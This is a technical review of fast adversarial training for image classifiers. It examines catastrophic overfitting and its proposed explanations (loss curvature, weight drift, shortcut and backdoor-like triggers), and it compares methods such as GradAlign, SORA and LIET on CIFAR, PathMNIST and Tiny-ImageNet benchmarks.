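Cheng and colleagues also trained on subsets of 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with a fixed number of updates. The gap shrank faster with more data for Free-m than for multi-step training, as the bounds predict. But more images also meant fewer sweeps through the data, so this experiment again can't separate the two effects.

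They also built a simultaneous version of TRADES and ran it five times. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap fell from 35.3 to 11.4 points, but test robustness stayed about the same, at 49.8% against 50.4%. On CIFAR-100, with a limit on the perturbation's overall length, test robustness rose from 35.6% to 40.0%. Free-trained networks also did better than multi-step ones under Square Attack and under perturbations generated on other networks, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain their scores.

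### Newer theory

Upper bounds alone can't rank two methods, since the method with the higher bound may have the smaller gap. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest proving results about the actual gap for linear classifiers or shallow networks. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* takes a step in that direction by analyzing two-layer networks with smooth activations, without assumptions about the data distribution.

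Early stopping, cyclic learning rates and weight averaging can also make multi-step training more stable without changing the attack, according to the analysis in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022). The paper adapts stability proofs to a worst-case loss that is only approximately smooth, with an error that depends on the perturbation radius.

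Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extended this work to several computers that train on separate data and average their weights with their neighbors. For a convex loss and a constant learning rate η, the gap after T updates is at most

2AηT · (Bε + A/N)

N is the number of training examples, A bounds how fast the loss changes with the weights, and B bounds how fast the loss's weight gradient changes with the input. More data shrinks the second term, while the first depends on the radius and keeps growing with training time. The error from unfinished optimization falls as 1/(ηT), so the total bound is lowest at an intermediate stopping time, which comes earlier for a larger radius. In tests with logistic regression, where a single formula gives the exact and unique inner maximum, the gap grew with both the radius and the number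 of updates. The proof assumes such a maximum, so it does not cover attacks that are still in progress when the weights change.

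## Why cheap training can suddenly lose its robustness

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during training, while the network still resists the attack it trains on. Under Pan's definition, which anyone can check against a training log, it occurs when PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. Researchers have proposed several causes, and each implies a remedy with its own drawback.

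### One collapse, batch by batch

Pan trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a radius of 8/255. Runs with three different random seeds all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. PGD-10 accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% from one epoch to the next. The log had only one entry per epoch, so Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. These are the readings just before and after the collapse.

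| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means that the two attacks push the image in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means that the directions are perpendicular. After the collapse, the training attack no longer found harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images, which explains why its clean accuracy rose. The running average of the weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout.

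Finer measurements showed some warning before the collapse. Accuracy dropped over about 75 batches, but the cosine had already fallen from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. Over the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, the cosine also fluctuated more and more, and each reading resembled the previous one more closely. Systems near a tipping point often behave this way. Logs with one entry per epoch are too coarse to be useful here. In such logs from Pan and Yao's benchmark, similar statistics flagged only 3 of 11 collapses.

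The network lost its robustness on some images earlier than on others. Of the validation images that were robust at first, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The network had classified these images with a smaller margin between the correct class and the next highest-scoring class. A second, independently trained network lost its robustness on images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

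### Curvature of the loss

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear within the radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point within the radius. In their FGSM run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. At the same time, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been nearly as strong an attack as PGD, with the loss under PGD never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

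Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced a collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one layer of four 3×3 filters, trained at a radius of 10/255. One filter became an edge detector, which amplifies differences between neighboring pixels and so amplifies noise. On clean images its output was mostly negative, so the ReLU after it gave zero almost everywhere. A little noise pushed nearly half the values above zero. The input gradient depends on which values are positive, so it changed almost completely. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to individual filters.

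Networks enter this state only during training. The alignment of an untrained ResNet-18 was 0.85, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that it is at least 0.5 for a very wide one-layer network with random weights. FGSM training therefore works at first and fails only once the network has learned weights that make the loss more curved.

Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start delays the collapse by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every perturbation in 10-step training to a corner of the allowed range, where each value changes by the full radius. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary 10-step training, so variety was not what mattered. They attribute the benefit to the shorter perturbations that a random start produces, which suffer less from curvature:

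L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The single step leaves out the last term, which grows with the square of the perturbation's length. A random start shortens the perturbation by 11%, which shrinks this term by about a fifth.

N-FGSM makes much longer perturbations and is more stable, so perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation. Results on ImageNet also conflict. At a radius of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's random-start run fell to 0.1% robust accuracy, while FGSM from the clean image kept 20.6%. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse at that radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their runs with other seeds, so which method failed may have been due to chance.

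At 16/255, random-start FGSM reached 22.24% if training stopped before the collapse, compared with 30.65% for 10-step training with the same stopping rule. Stopping early avoids the collapse but often gives up clean accuracy as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore designed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for poor alignment to the FGSM training loss:

Ω = E [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η) ) ]

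Each value of the noise η is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. These CIFAR-10 results are percentages averaged over five seeds, without early stopping. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Training | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02 | 73.76 | 0.00 |
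| Random-start FGSM | 45.10 | 72.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58 | 58.46 | 28.88 |
| Free-8 | 45.90 | 48.10 | 0.00 |
| 2-step | 48.43 | 68.65 | 9.92 |
| 2-step with GradAlign | 47.76 | 61.38 | 29.80 |
| 10-step | 50.04 | 60.28 | 33.24 |

Free-8 still collapsed at the larger radius. Curvature can make its full-radius steps inaccurate, just as it does FGSM's. On SVHN at 12/255, Free-8 failed differently: it predicted the same class for every image and scored 18.50% on both clean and attacked images. At 8/255 it averaged 43.16%, with a standard deviation of 12.3 points. One such failure in five runs would produce that average and spread if the other four runs scored about 49%, so Free-8 did well in the runs that didn't fail.

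GradAlign takes a lot of compute because its penalty is computed from gradients. Lowering the penalty requires calculating how the input gradients change with the weights, which means backpropagating through a backward pass. Training with GradAlign took about three times as long as with FGSM, equivalent to about six passes per update, while 2-step training needs three. At 8/255, 2-step training was faster and slightly more robust, so GradAlign is worth the extra compute only at radii where training would otherwise collapse. It also needs more memory, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to reduce their ImageNet batches from 224 to 180 images and from 128 to 100.

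The penalty weight needs tuning too. The 2020 GradAlign runs used weights of 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and 2.5 at 8/255 on SVHN. Choosing these weights by test-set results slightly favors GradAlign in the table. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), all three GradAlign runs at 16/255 collapsed, although the 2020 runs at that radius were stable. Too small a weight may explain the difference, but the two groups also trained with different learning rates.

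### Steps of a fixed length

Teymourian and colleagues took a collapsed network that had been trained on FGSM steps of 8/255 and tested it with steps of other lengths along the attack direction, including steps in the opposite direction. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at 6/255 and −2/255. The network had learned to classify correctly where the training attack lands, but it still failed at some points between there and the original input. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training with large steps of a fixed length that vary little in direction.

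A collapse seems to come from combining a fixed perturbation length with a direction that the attack computes only once. A fixed length does not cause a collapse by itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 10-step training with every perturbation in a corner also used a fixed length, and it was as robust as the ordinary version.

SORA adjusts the step length to the curvature. To detect curvature cheaply, Teymourian and colleagues use an alignment measure called PertAlign:

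cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x′), ∇ₓL(θ, x′ + δ) ), where x′ = x + η

GradAlign compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point, while PertAlign compares the gradients at the start and end of the attack. Training already computes nearly all of both PertAlign gradients. The attack needs the first, and the weight update produces the second if the backward pass continues through the first layer, as it does in Free-m. The trainer only reads PertAlign's value and never differentiates it, which avoids GradAlign's main source of extra computation. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy diverged.

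The step-size rule uses the same two gradients, g at the start and g′ at the end. With p = sign(g), the loss initially rises along p with slope ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of g. At the end of the step, the slope is p · g′. If the slope changes at a constant rate, the best step ends where it reaches zero:

α* = min( α_max, α₀ / (1 − v) ), where v is a running average of p · g′ / ‖g‖₁

When v is 1 or more, the loss is not flattening and the step has its maximum length, α_max = 2ε. SORA sets α₀ to 0.02, about 5 brightness levels. The step is about 10 levels if the slope has fallen by half (v = 0.5) and about 5 levels if it has fallen to zero. Teymourian and colleagues explain in their conference slides that the step can be longer when alignment is high, because a single step then finds nearly what several steps would find, and must be shorter when alignment is low.

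The formula would be exact for a quadratic loss if the step just taken had length α₀. SORA instead draws a separate length between 0 and α* for each input value, so the formula gives only a rough estimate. SORA also applies the length it computed on one minibatch to the next. Teymourian and colleagues defend this by arguing that a collapse affects the whole dataset. That is only partly consistent with Pan's measurements, in which some images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median. One common step length may be too long for those images.

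On CIFAR-10 the rule had little effect, because the step stayed at its maximum except in a few early batches. SORA's stability there must come from its noise, random step lengths and unclipped perturbations. The rule mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue. These are the results, in percent, for an 18-layer network at a radius of 8/255.

| Training | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST AutoAttack | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 AutoAttack |
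|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54 | 0.42 | 15.98 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 74.86 | 1.90 | 49.38 | 15.52 |
| AAER | 81.43 | 1.89 | 48.26 | 17.18 |
| SORA | 84.88 | 35.54 | 57.26 | 18.56 |

AAER penalizes adversarial examples that fail to raise the loss. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA's advantage was mostly in clean accuracy.

Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA on PathMNIST with parts of the method removed. The full method scored 45.56% under PGD-10. Without the random step lengths it scored 45.35%, and without the curvature rule it scored 17.23%. On this dataset, avoiding steps that are too long matters far more than varying their length. This supports the curvature explanation better than the idea that the network memorizes one step length.

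SORA needs the same two passes as ordinary single-step training, plus a little work in the first layer, and uses almost no extra memory. It used the same settings in every experiment. Teymourian and colleagues used the best published settings for the other methods, and they report that even a search found no settings that worked on PathMNIST without doing much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10. If that holds elsewhere, SORA's greatest saving is in tuning.

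Mehouachi and Jabari, in *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, attribute the sudden loss of robustness to the shape of the perturbation. FGSM changes every input value by the full radius, even when only a few values affect the loss much. Suppose 30 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image have a gradient of 1 and the rest have a gradient of 0.001. If the loss were linear, changing only those 30 would achieve 91% of the increase from changing all of them, with a perturbation one tenth as long. Changing the other 3,042 adds little to that increase but can move the image into regions where the loss curves. Mehouachi and Jabari observe that at small perturbation sizes, collapses occur mainly when the limit applies to each value separately rather than to the perturbation's overall length. Their method moves between the two kinds of limit according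 to how concentrated the gradient is, without noise or an added penalty.

### Drift in the weights

Pan asks why training does not repair the damage once it has begun. To find out, Pan measured the training loss on the straight line between the averaged weights w̄, which stay robust, and the current weights w:

w(a) = w̄ + a · (w − w̄), for a from 0 to 1

Pan did this for twelve pairs of saved weights, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the training attack at every point. On all twelve lines, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. On the six lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly beyond a = 0.6. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

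The 7.5% change in loss may be more substantial than it looks. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, so the training target for the correct class is 0.64 instead of 1. With ten classes, the smoothed loss cannot fall below 1.44, and a network that assigns equal probability to every class already scores 2.30. If Pan's measurement included the smoothing, a 7.5% change from a loss of 1.9 covers about a sixth of the range between those two values. The lines also start from the averaged weights, so they do not directly show whether the loss of the unaveraged weights fell as the network collapsed.

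If the weights take a random walk during training, averaging them delays the drift but does not remove it, because the running average wanders too. The plain average of a long walk has a third of the variance of its endpoint. Pan argues that averaging cancels out the drift, but the informal proof contradicts itself by assuming that the displacement is stationary while also having the displacement of the current weights grow with training time. The benchmark logs fit a random walk better. In 11 collapsed runs on CIFAR-10, the averaged weights also collapsed in four, between 6 and 24 epochs later. In nine runs on CIFAR-100, they collapsed every time, up to 29 epochs later.

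A delay still helps if the trainer notices the problem in time. Pan's remedy measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the trainer replaces the current weights with the averaged ones and continues. At least three epochs must pass between resets, and a run may have at most five resets. The threshold is based on observed drops in accuracy, which never exceeded 6.5 points in healthy runs and were at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of every collapse. In one run, a threshold of 8 led to a final AutoAttack score of 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, after the averaged weights had also begun to deteriorate, and the score was 7.94%.

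The reset needs a training method whose average stays robust. Pan combines the ordinary loss on clean images with two penalties on the difference between the network's clean and adversarial outputs. One compares the outputs image by image. The other, taken from a single-step method called NuAT, puts the differences for the whole minibatch into one matrix and penalizes the sum of its singular values. The loss never compares the adversarial outputs directly with the labels, so all the network's robustness comes from keeping its clean and adversarial outputs close.

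| Dataset | Pan's method, AutoAttack (%) | Multi-step with weight averaging (%) | Runs | Runs with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.45 | 50.49 | 4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15 | 26.90 | 4 | 0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.47 | 19.77 | 3 | 0 |

These scores are good for a method that takes about half as long as multi-step training, but the reset contributed little to them. With the reset disabled, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, with AutoAttack scores of about 7.5%. With it enabled, none collapsed, but the trainer reset the weights in only one of the four. The other seed that had previously collapsed reached 50.40% without a reset, so something else must have prevented the collapse. Pan notes that adding measurements to the code changes the random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse.

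The best evidence for the reset is a second experiment on the seed that needed it. At epoch 18, Pan replaced the weights with their average, regardless of any warning signs, and the run finished at 49.99%. This shows that returning to the average can save a run, whatever triggers the return. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

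With the reset, plain FGSM training reached 38.34%, no better than with the weight average alone. Pan explains that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction and pulls the average with it. If so, something is pushing the weights in that direction, and the theory of random wandering does not describe plain FGSM training, which is the case Pan measured most closely and the source of the twelve lines.

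Pan also found a failure that the reset cannot catch. One collapsed run kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 59.2% on the validation images until the end of training, while its accuracy on test images under PGD-50 fell to 25.6%.

The reset adds no passes, since the benchmark protocol already computes the average and the validation score. Outside that protocol, a trainer would have to compute both. Most of the extra compute goes to tuning. Pan chose the weight of the matrix penalty by trial, settling on 4.0 for CIFAR-10, 1.25 for CIFAR-100 and 1.0 for Tiny-ImageNet. Pan lists 32 runs on CIFAR-100, only four of them with the final settings. The other 28 would take about 29 hours at 1.05 hours each, and each run saves about one hour compared with multi-step training. A user could skip some of those runs, which tested other ideas, but a search like this can easily use up the time saved.

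### Learned shortcuts

Another explanation is that the network learns an easy way to meet the training objective without becoming robust. Lin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, connects this to abnormal adversarial examples, which are perturbed images with a lower loss than the originals. The attack has made these images easier to classify because its step went past a peak in the loss to a lower point on the other side.

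Lin describes a feedback loop in which training on an abnormal example makes the network confident at a point beyond the peak. This further distorts the boundary between classes, so the next attack produces more abnormal examples. Lin's remedy, AAER, adds a penalty that suppresses these examples. In Teymourian and colleagues' comparison, AAER did fairly well on ImageNet-100 but gave almost no robustness on PathMNIST.

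The timing suggests that abnormal examples speed up a collapse more than they start it. Teymourian and colleagues tracked several warning signs in the same run, and the share of abnormal examples rose only after PertAlign had begun to fall. The curvature appeared before the abnormal examples, which probably made it worse.

Lin also argues that collapsed networks depend on pseudo-robust shortcuts, paths through the layers that resist the training attack without making the network robust in general. The remedy is to disrupt those paths by perturbing the weights during training. Zhao and colleagues list an AutoAttack score of 19.55% for this method at a radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

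Zhao and colleagues compare the shortcut to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them a chosen label. The network learns to output that label whenever the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise. Unlearnable examples work similarly, but every training image carries a perturbation that reveals its correct label, so the network learns the perturbation and ignores the picture. Zhao and colleagues think FGSM perturbations become weak triggers of this second kind. The idea resembles the label leaking in Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network.

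To test this, they looked for patterns that perturbations of the same class have in common. For each class t, they kept a running average of the attack's directions:

mₜ ← 0.9 · mₜ + 0.1 · (average direction for class t in this minibatch)

They then added a term to the training loss that rewards perturbations for differing from their class average. If the network relies on class-wide triggers, this should remove them, and training did remain stable. They also tried two remedies from backdoor research. One trains a collapsed network on clean images for an epoch, and the other penalizes outlier weights, whose size differs greatly from the average in their layer. These are the final results on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, in percent.

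| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 80.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With the class-pattern term | 73.34 | 21.00 | 14.76 |
| With a clean epoch after the collapse | 73.79 | 21.75 | 15.11 |
| With the outlier penalty | 74.84 | 22.70 | 15.70 |
| NuAT | 75.29 | 23.44 | 18.06 |

The class-pattern result is the most direct evidence for triggers, but the printed formula cannot produce it. The term depends on the sign of the input gradient. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its derivative is zero there and the term cannot update the weights. The code must do something that the formula leaves out. If it differentiates the input gradient itself, the method needs as much compute as GradAlign and may also smooth the loss, so its success would not show that triggers were the cause.

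Other measurements fit the trigger explanation poorly. The directions of the perturbations differed clearly between classes in a stable network but overlapped almost completely in a collapsed one. If the perturbations revealed the label after collapse, their directions should differ more between classes, not less. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, although the network's outputs for them were more uniform.

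Training on clean images is the remedy that needs the least compute, since it takes one pass per update. But Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to come back. When they updated only the first layers, all three random-start runs collapsed again.

The outlier penalty is more durable. For a weight w in a layer whose average absolute weight is w̄ₗ, it is approximately

exp( |w − w̄ₗ| / w̄ₗ − 10 ) · |w − w̄ₗ|

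The exponential factor is 0.007 when the deviation is five times the layer average, 1 at ten times and 7.4 at twelve times. The penalty is therefore tiny for ordinary weights and very large for extreme ones. All three runs stayed stable, whereas an ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent the collapse, and cutting off extreme weights made training unstable. The exponential penalty adds no passes and hardly any memory. In a related experiment without adversarial training, it raised the training time from 15.4 to 15.5 minutes. Robustness suffered when its threshold was much lower or higher than ten.

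Zhao and colleagues also combined the outlier penalty with FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from gradient information gathered in earlier passes over the training data. That version reached 32.73% under PGD-50 but only 22.21% under AutoAttack. The gap of more than ten points makes the PGD score a poor measure of the robustness that remains.

A related experiment tested whether the outlier penalty, which prevents collapses, also works on unlearnable examples. With perturbations of 6/255, ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 10.05%, about the same as guessing, and adding the penalty raised it to 86.48%. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 46.57%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that a collapse is a milder form of the same problem. But the penalty prevented collapses at 16/255, twice the size at which it began to fail on unlearnable examples, so perturbation size alone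 does not determine whether it works.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Several of these explanations describe the same event in different ways. When the loss curves strongly within the radius, a full-length step can overshoot its peak and produce an abnormal example. This is more likely when the gradient is concentrated in a few values, because most of the step's length then does little to raise the loss. Training on such examples pushes the network to curve the loss further. This sequence fits the order in which Teymourian and colleagues saw the warning signs, and it explains why adding noise, shortening the step and penalizing curvature can all help.

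The main disagreement is over what moves the weights. If the network learns a shortcut, the training loss should fall as it does so, and the rise in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run suggests such a fall. If the weights only drift, as Pan argues, the loss should stay nearly flat along the way. It is also possible that the weights first drift to a place where the shortcut works and the loss then falls steeply. The timing of the collapses doesn't show which explanation is right. Plain FGSM runs with different seeds collapsed within three epochs of one another, which suggests a steady push. But half of the runs with Pan's method never collapsed, so chance plays a part in those runs.

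An experiment could test whether the network is learning a shortcut or its weights are drifting. A researcher would save the unaveraged weights shortly before a collapse and restart training from them many times, with the minibatches in a different order each time. During each run, the researcher would regularly compute the loss on all the training images, without label smoothing. If the network is learning a shortcut, the weights should move in much the same direction in every run, and the loss should fall along that direction before robustness disappears. If the weights are drifting, they should move in different directions, and the runs should collapse at very different times or not at all, with no consistent fall in the loss beforehand.

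The explanations also differ on where the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a small number of outlier weights form the shortcut. Pan took a collapsed network and restored the fifth of its weight blocks that had changed most to their earlier values. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Pan concludes that the damage is spread through the network, but the experiment restored whole blocks rather than individual outliers. Resetting only the outliers, with an equal number of randomly chosen weights reset as a control, would test Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis directly.

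A simple way to test for triggers is to compute the perturbation for a picture of a cat and add it to a picture of a dog. If the perturbation encodes the label, a collapsed network should tend to classify the dog picture as a cat. If the perturbation works only because of how the loss curves around the original picture, adding it to the dog picture should not favor any particular class.

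## What a controlled comparison shows

Scores from separate papers often cannot settle which training method is more robust, because a small difference in setup can reverse the ranking. The TRADES paper reported that TRADES was more robust than plain PGD training when both used a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.0002. Rice and colleagues found the reverse, but they used 0.0005 for PGD training and 0.0002 for TRADES. When another group used 0.0005 for both, TRADES was again more robust.

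To remove such differences, Pan and Yao rewrote every method in their FastAT Benchmark in a single codebase.

### Setup and main results

The benchmark uses a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet. Every run lasts 100 epochs, with batches of 128 images, a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005, label smoothing of 0.4 and no outside data. Pan gives the perturbation radius as 8/255. The final model is the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out training images, measured after each epoch. Each method has three runs with different random seeds.

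The tests are PGD with up to 50 steps, AutoAttack and the CR attack. The CR attack, from *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, lets the perturbation temporarily exceed the radius during the search, then forces it back inside.

These are AutoAttack accuracies in percent and training times in seconds for ten of the methods.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
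|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-m | 44.34 | 1,979 | 21.76 | 13.51 | 8,293 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09 | 1,902 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 8,129 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 1,941 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 8,163 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 | 1,824 | 26.20 | 18.74 | 10,000 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 5,612 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 35,944 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 | 2,647 | 26.29 | 19.55 | 11,200 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 2,937 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 15,309 |
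| LIET | 49.99 | 2,605 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 11,463 |
| Multi-step | 44.33 | 6,954 | 21.44 | 17.04 | 28,575 |
| Multi-step, averaged | 50.49 | 7,027 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 28,573 |

*Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence* (Zhao et al., 2023) introduces FGSM-RS-CS, a version of random-start FGSM that limits how much the loss may change between neighboring epochs.

The best single-step methods come close to multi-step training with weight averaging. LIET scored half a point lower on CIFAR-10 and a quarter of a point lower on CIFAR-100, while taking 33% to 37% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet it scored 0.11 points higher. Pan and Yao write that it surpasses averaged multi-step training there, but the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the multi-step runs (0.16).

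LIET also had lower clean accuracy than averaged multi-step training on all three datasets. The largest gap was on CIFAR-100, where LIET reached 50.47% and averaged multi-step training 57.62%. FGSM-PGI may be the better choice there, with 56.61% clean accuracy and only a third of a point less robustness than LIET.

Using PGD scores alone would have changed which method ranked first. On CIFAR-10, LIET scored 1.8 points higher than averaged multi-step training under PGD-50 but lower under AutoAttack. The accuracy of SSAT, a single-step method that chooses among several step lengths, fell from 51.46% under PGD-50 to 38.33% under AutoAttack.

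### How LIET works

LIET is designed to counter label leaking. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* describes an experiment similar to the cat-and-dog test for triggers. After catastrophic overfitting, perturbations computed on certain images made other images more likely to receive the intended label. This supports the trigger explanation, but the effect was strong only at a radius of 16/255 and was hardly detectable at 8/255, the radius in the benchmark.

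To find the label information, LIET computes an FGSM perturbation for each class on a uniform gray image. Gray contains no picture, so whatever the perturbation encodes must come mainly from the class label. For each training image, the trainer then does the following:

1. Add the pattern for the image's own class or subtract it, choosing at random.
2. Compute the FGSM direction at this shifted image.
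3. Apply the resulting perturbation to the original image, without the class pattern.
4. Train on the perturbed image with smoothed labels and a penalty on the difference between the network's clean and adversarial outputs.

The trainer refreshes the class patterns every 10 or 20 minibatches, depending on the dataset, so they add very little computation. The penalty also requires the network's output on the clean image, which probably explains most of the 34% extra time over N-FGSM on CIFAR-10.

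FGSM-PGI and NuAT also penalize differences between a network's outputs for two versions of the same image. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, derive a justification for such penalties. Let Δ be the change in the network's output scores when the perturbation is added, and let ∇L be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to those scores. Cross-entropy curves only so much as the scores change, which gives

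adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + Δ · ∇L + ¼ · ‖Δ‖²

Suppose a two-class network gives a clean image scores of 2 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and a perturbation changes them to 1 and 0.5. The clean loss is 0.13 and the two remaining terms are 0.18 and 0.31, so the bound is 0.62, while the adversarial loss is 0.47. Lowering the bound makes the network accurate on the clean image and less sensitive to the perturbation.

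You and Lee report that training on this bound improved the robustness of existing fast methods without a stronger attack. But the bound limits the loss only for the perturbation that the attack found, so it does not cover any worse perturbation that a single step misses.

The benchmark's CIFAR-10 results fit the view that these penalties help, since FGSM-PGI, NuAT and LIET all scored about two points more than N-FGSM. However, the penalties can easily fail on other datasets. NuAT was the best single-step method on CIFAR-10 but had the lowest AutoAttack score in the benchmark's tables for both other datasets. GAT, which uses a related penalty, scored 1.4 points more than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 points less on Tiny-ImageNet. These reversals are hard to reconcile with Pan and Yao's statement that the rankings broadly hold across datasets.

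NuAT may have failed because of its settings. In the LIET experiments, it scored 19.55% on Tiny-ImageNet, nearly twice its benchmark score. Pan's own method, which includes NuAT's penalty, also failed on the harder datasets until it used a smaller penalty weight. Pan and Yao share some settings across all methods and set others separately for each method, so a fair comparison still depends on how well the separate settings are tuned.

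### Which multi-step score to compare with

Pan and Yao state that they applied weight averaging to every method, yet they list multi-step training both with and without it. Memory use suggests that the unaveraged row is the only exception. On CIFAR-10, unaveraged multi-step training peaked at 1.30 GB, while averaged multi-step training, FGSM and N-FGSM all peaked at 1.39 GB. The same 0.09 GB gap appears on Tiny-ImageNet. Two extra copies of the network's 11 million weights would take up about that much memory, and averaging needs at least one. Pan also describes averaging as having rescued plain FGSM's score in the benchmark.

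The averaged row is therefore the like-for-like comparison for the fast methods. On CIFAR-10, Free-m appears to match unaveraged multi-step training in 28% of the training time, but it is 6.2 points less robust than the averaged version.

Averaging helped multi-step training less on the harder datasets. It raised AutoAttack accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points.

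Averaging alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain on CIFAR-10, because the unaveraged run did unusually badly. It reached 48.35% under PGD-10, whereas Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network of the same depth reached 53.1% under PGD. Jia and colleagues' multi-step network scored 48.68% under AutoAttack, 4.4 points more than the benchmark's. In the LIET experiments, unaveraged training also scored 48.68% and averaged training scored 50.26%, a gain of only 1.6 points. The LIET figure of 48.68% may not be a separate measurement, though, since the unaveraged scores on all three datasets are identical to those Jia and colleagues published.

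The benchmark's unaveraged network had 85.35% clean accuracy but low robust accuracy, a pattern that robust overfitting produces. Keeping the best checkpoint should have prevented most of this. Perhaps the unaveraged run did not follow the same selection rule, or it lacked label smoothing. Either way, averaging would probably add about two points on CIFAR-10 to a multi-step run stopped at the right time. Early stopping could also have closed the rest of the six-point gap in robustness.

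### Whether Free-m had a fair test

Free-m falls further behind on harder datasets. It reached 88% of the robust accuracy of averaged multi-step training on CIFAR-10, 81% on CIFAR-100 and 68% on Tiny-ImageNet. Its gap to N-FGSM, which took almost the same time, also grew from 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 to 5.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. This agrees with the earlier ImageNet results, where Free-m lost accuracy when more replays left fewer passes through the data.

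Pan and Yao do not report m, although Free-8 was about 13 points more robust than Free-2 in Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs. In the benchmark, Free-m took 1,979 seconds and plain FGSM training 1,996, so Free-m probably made about 200 passes per image. That would fit Free-2 with 100 sweeps, Free-4 with 50 or Free-8 with 25. Shafahi and colleagues' rule of matching the compute of ordinary training would have allowed only 100 passes, so a lack of compute does not explain Free-m's low score.

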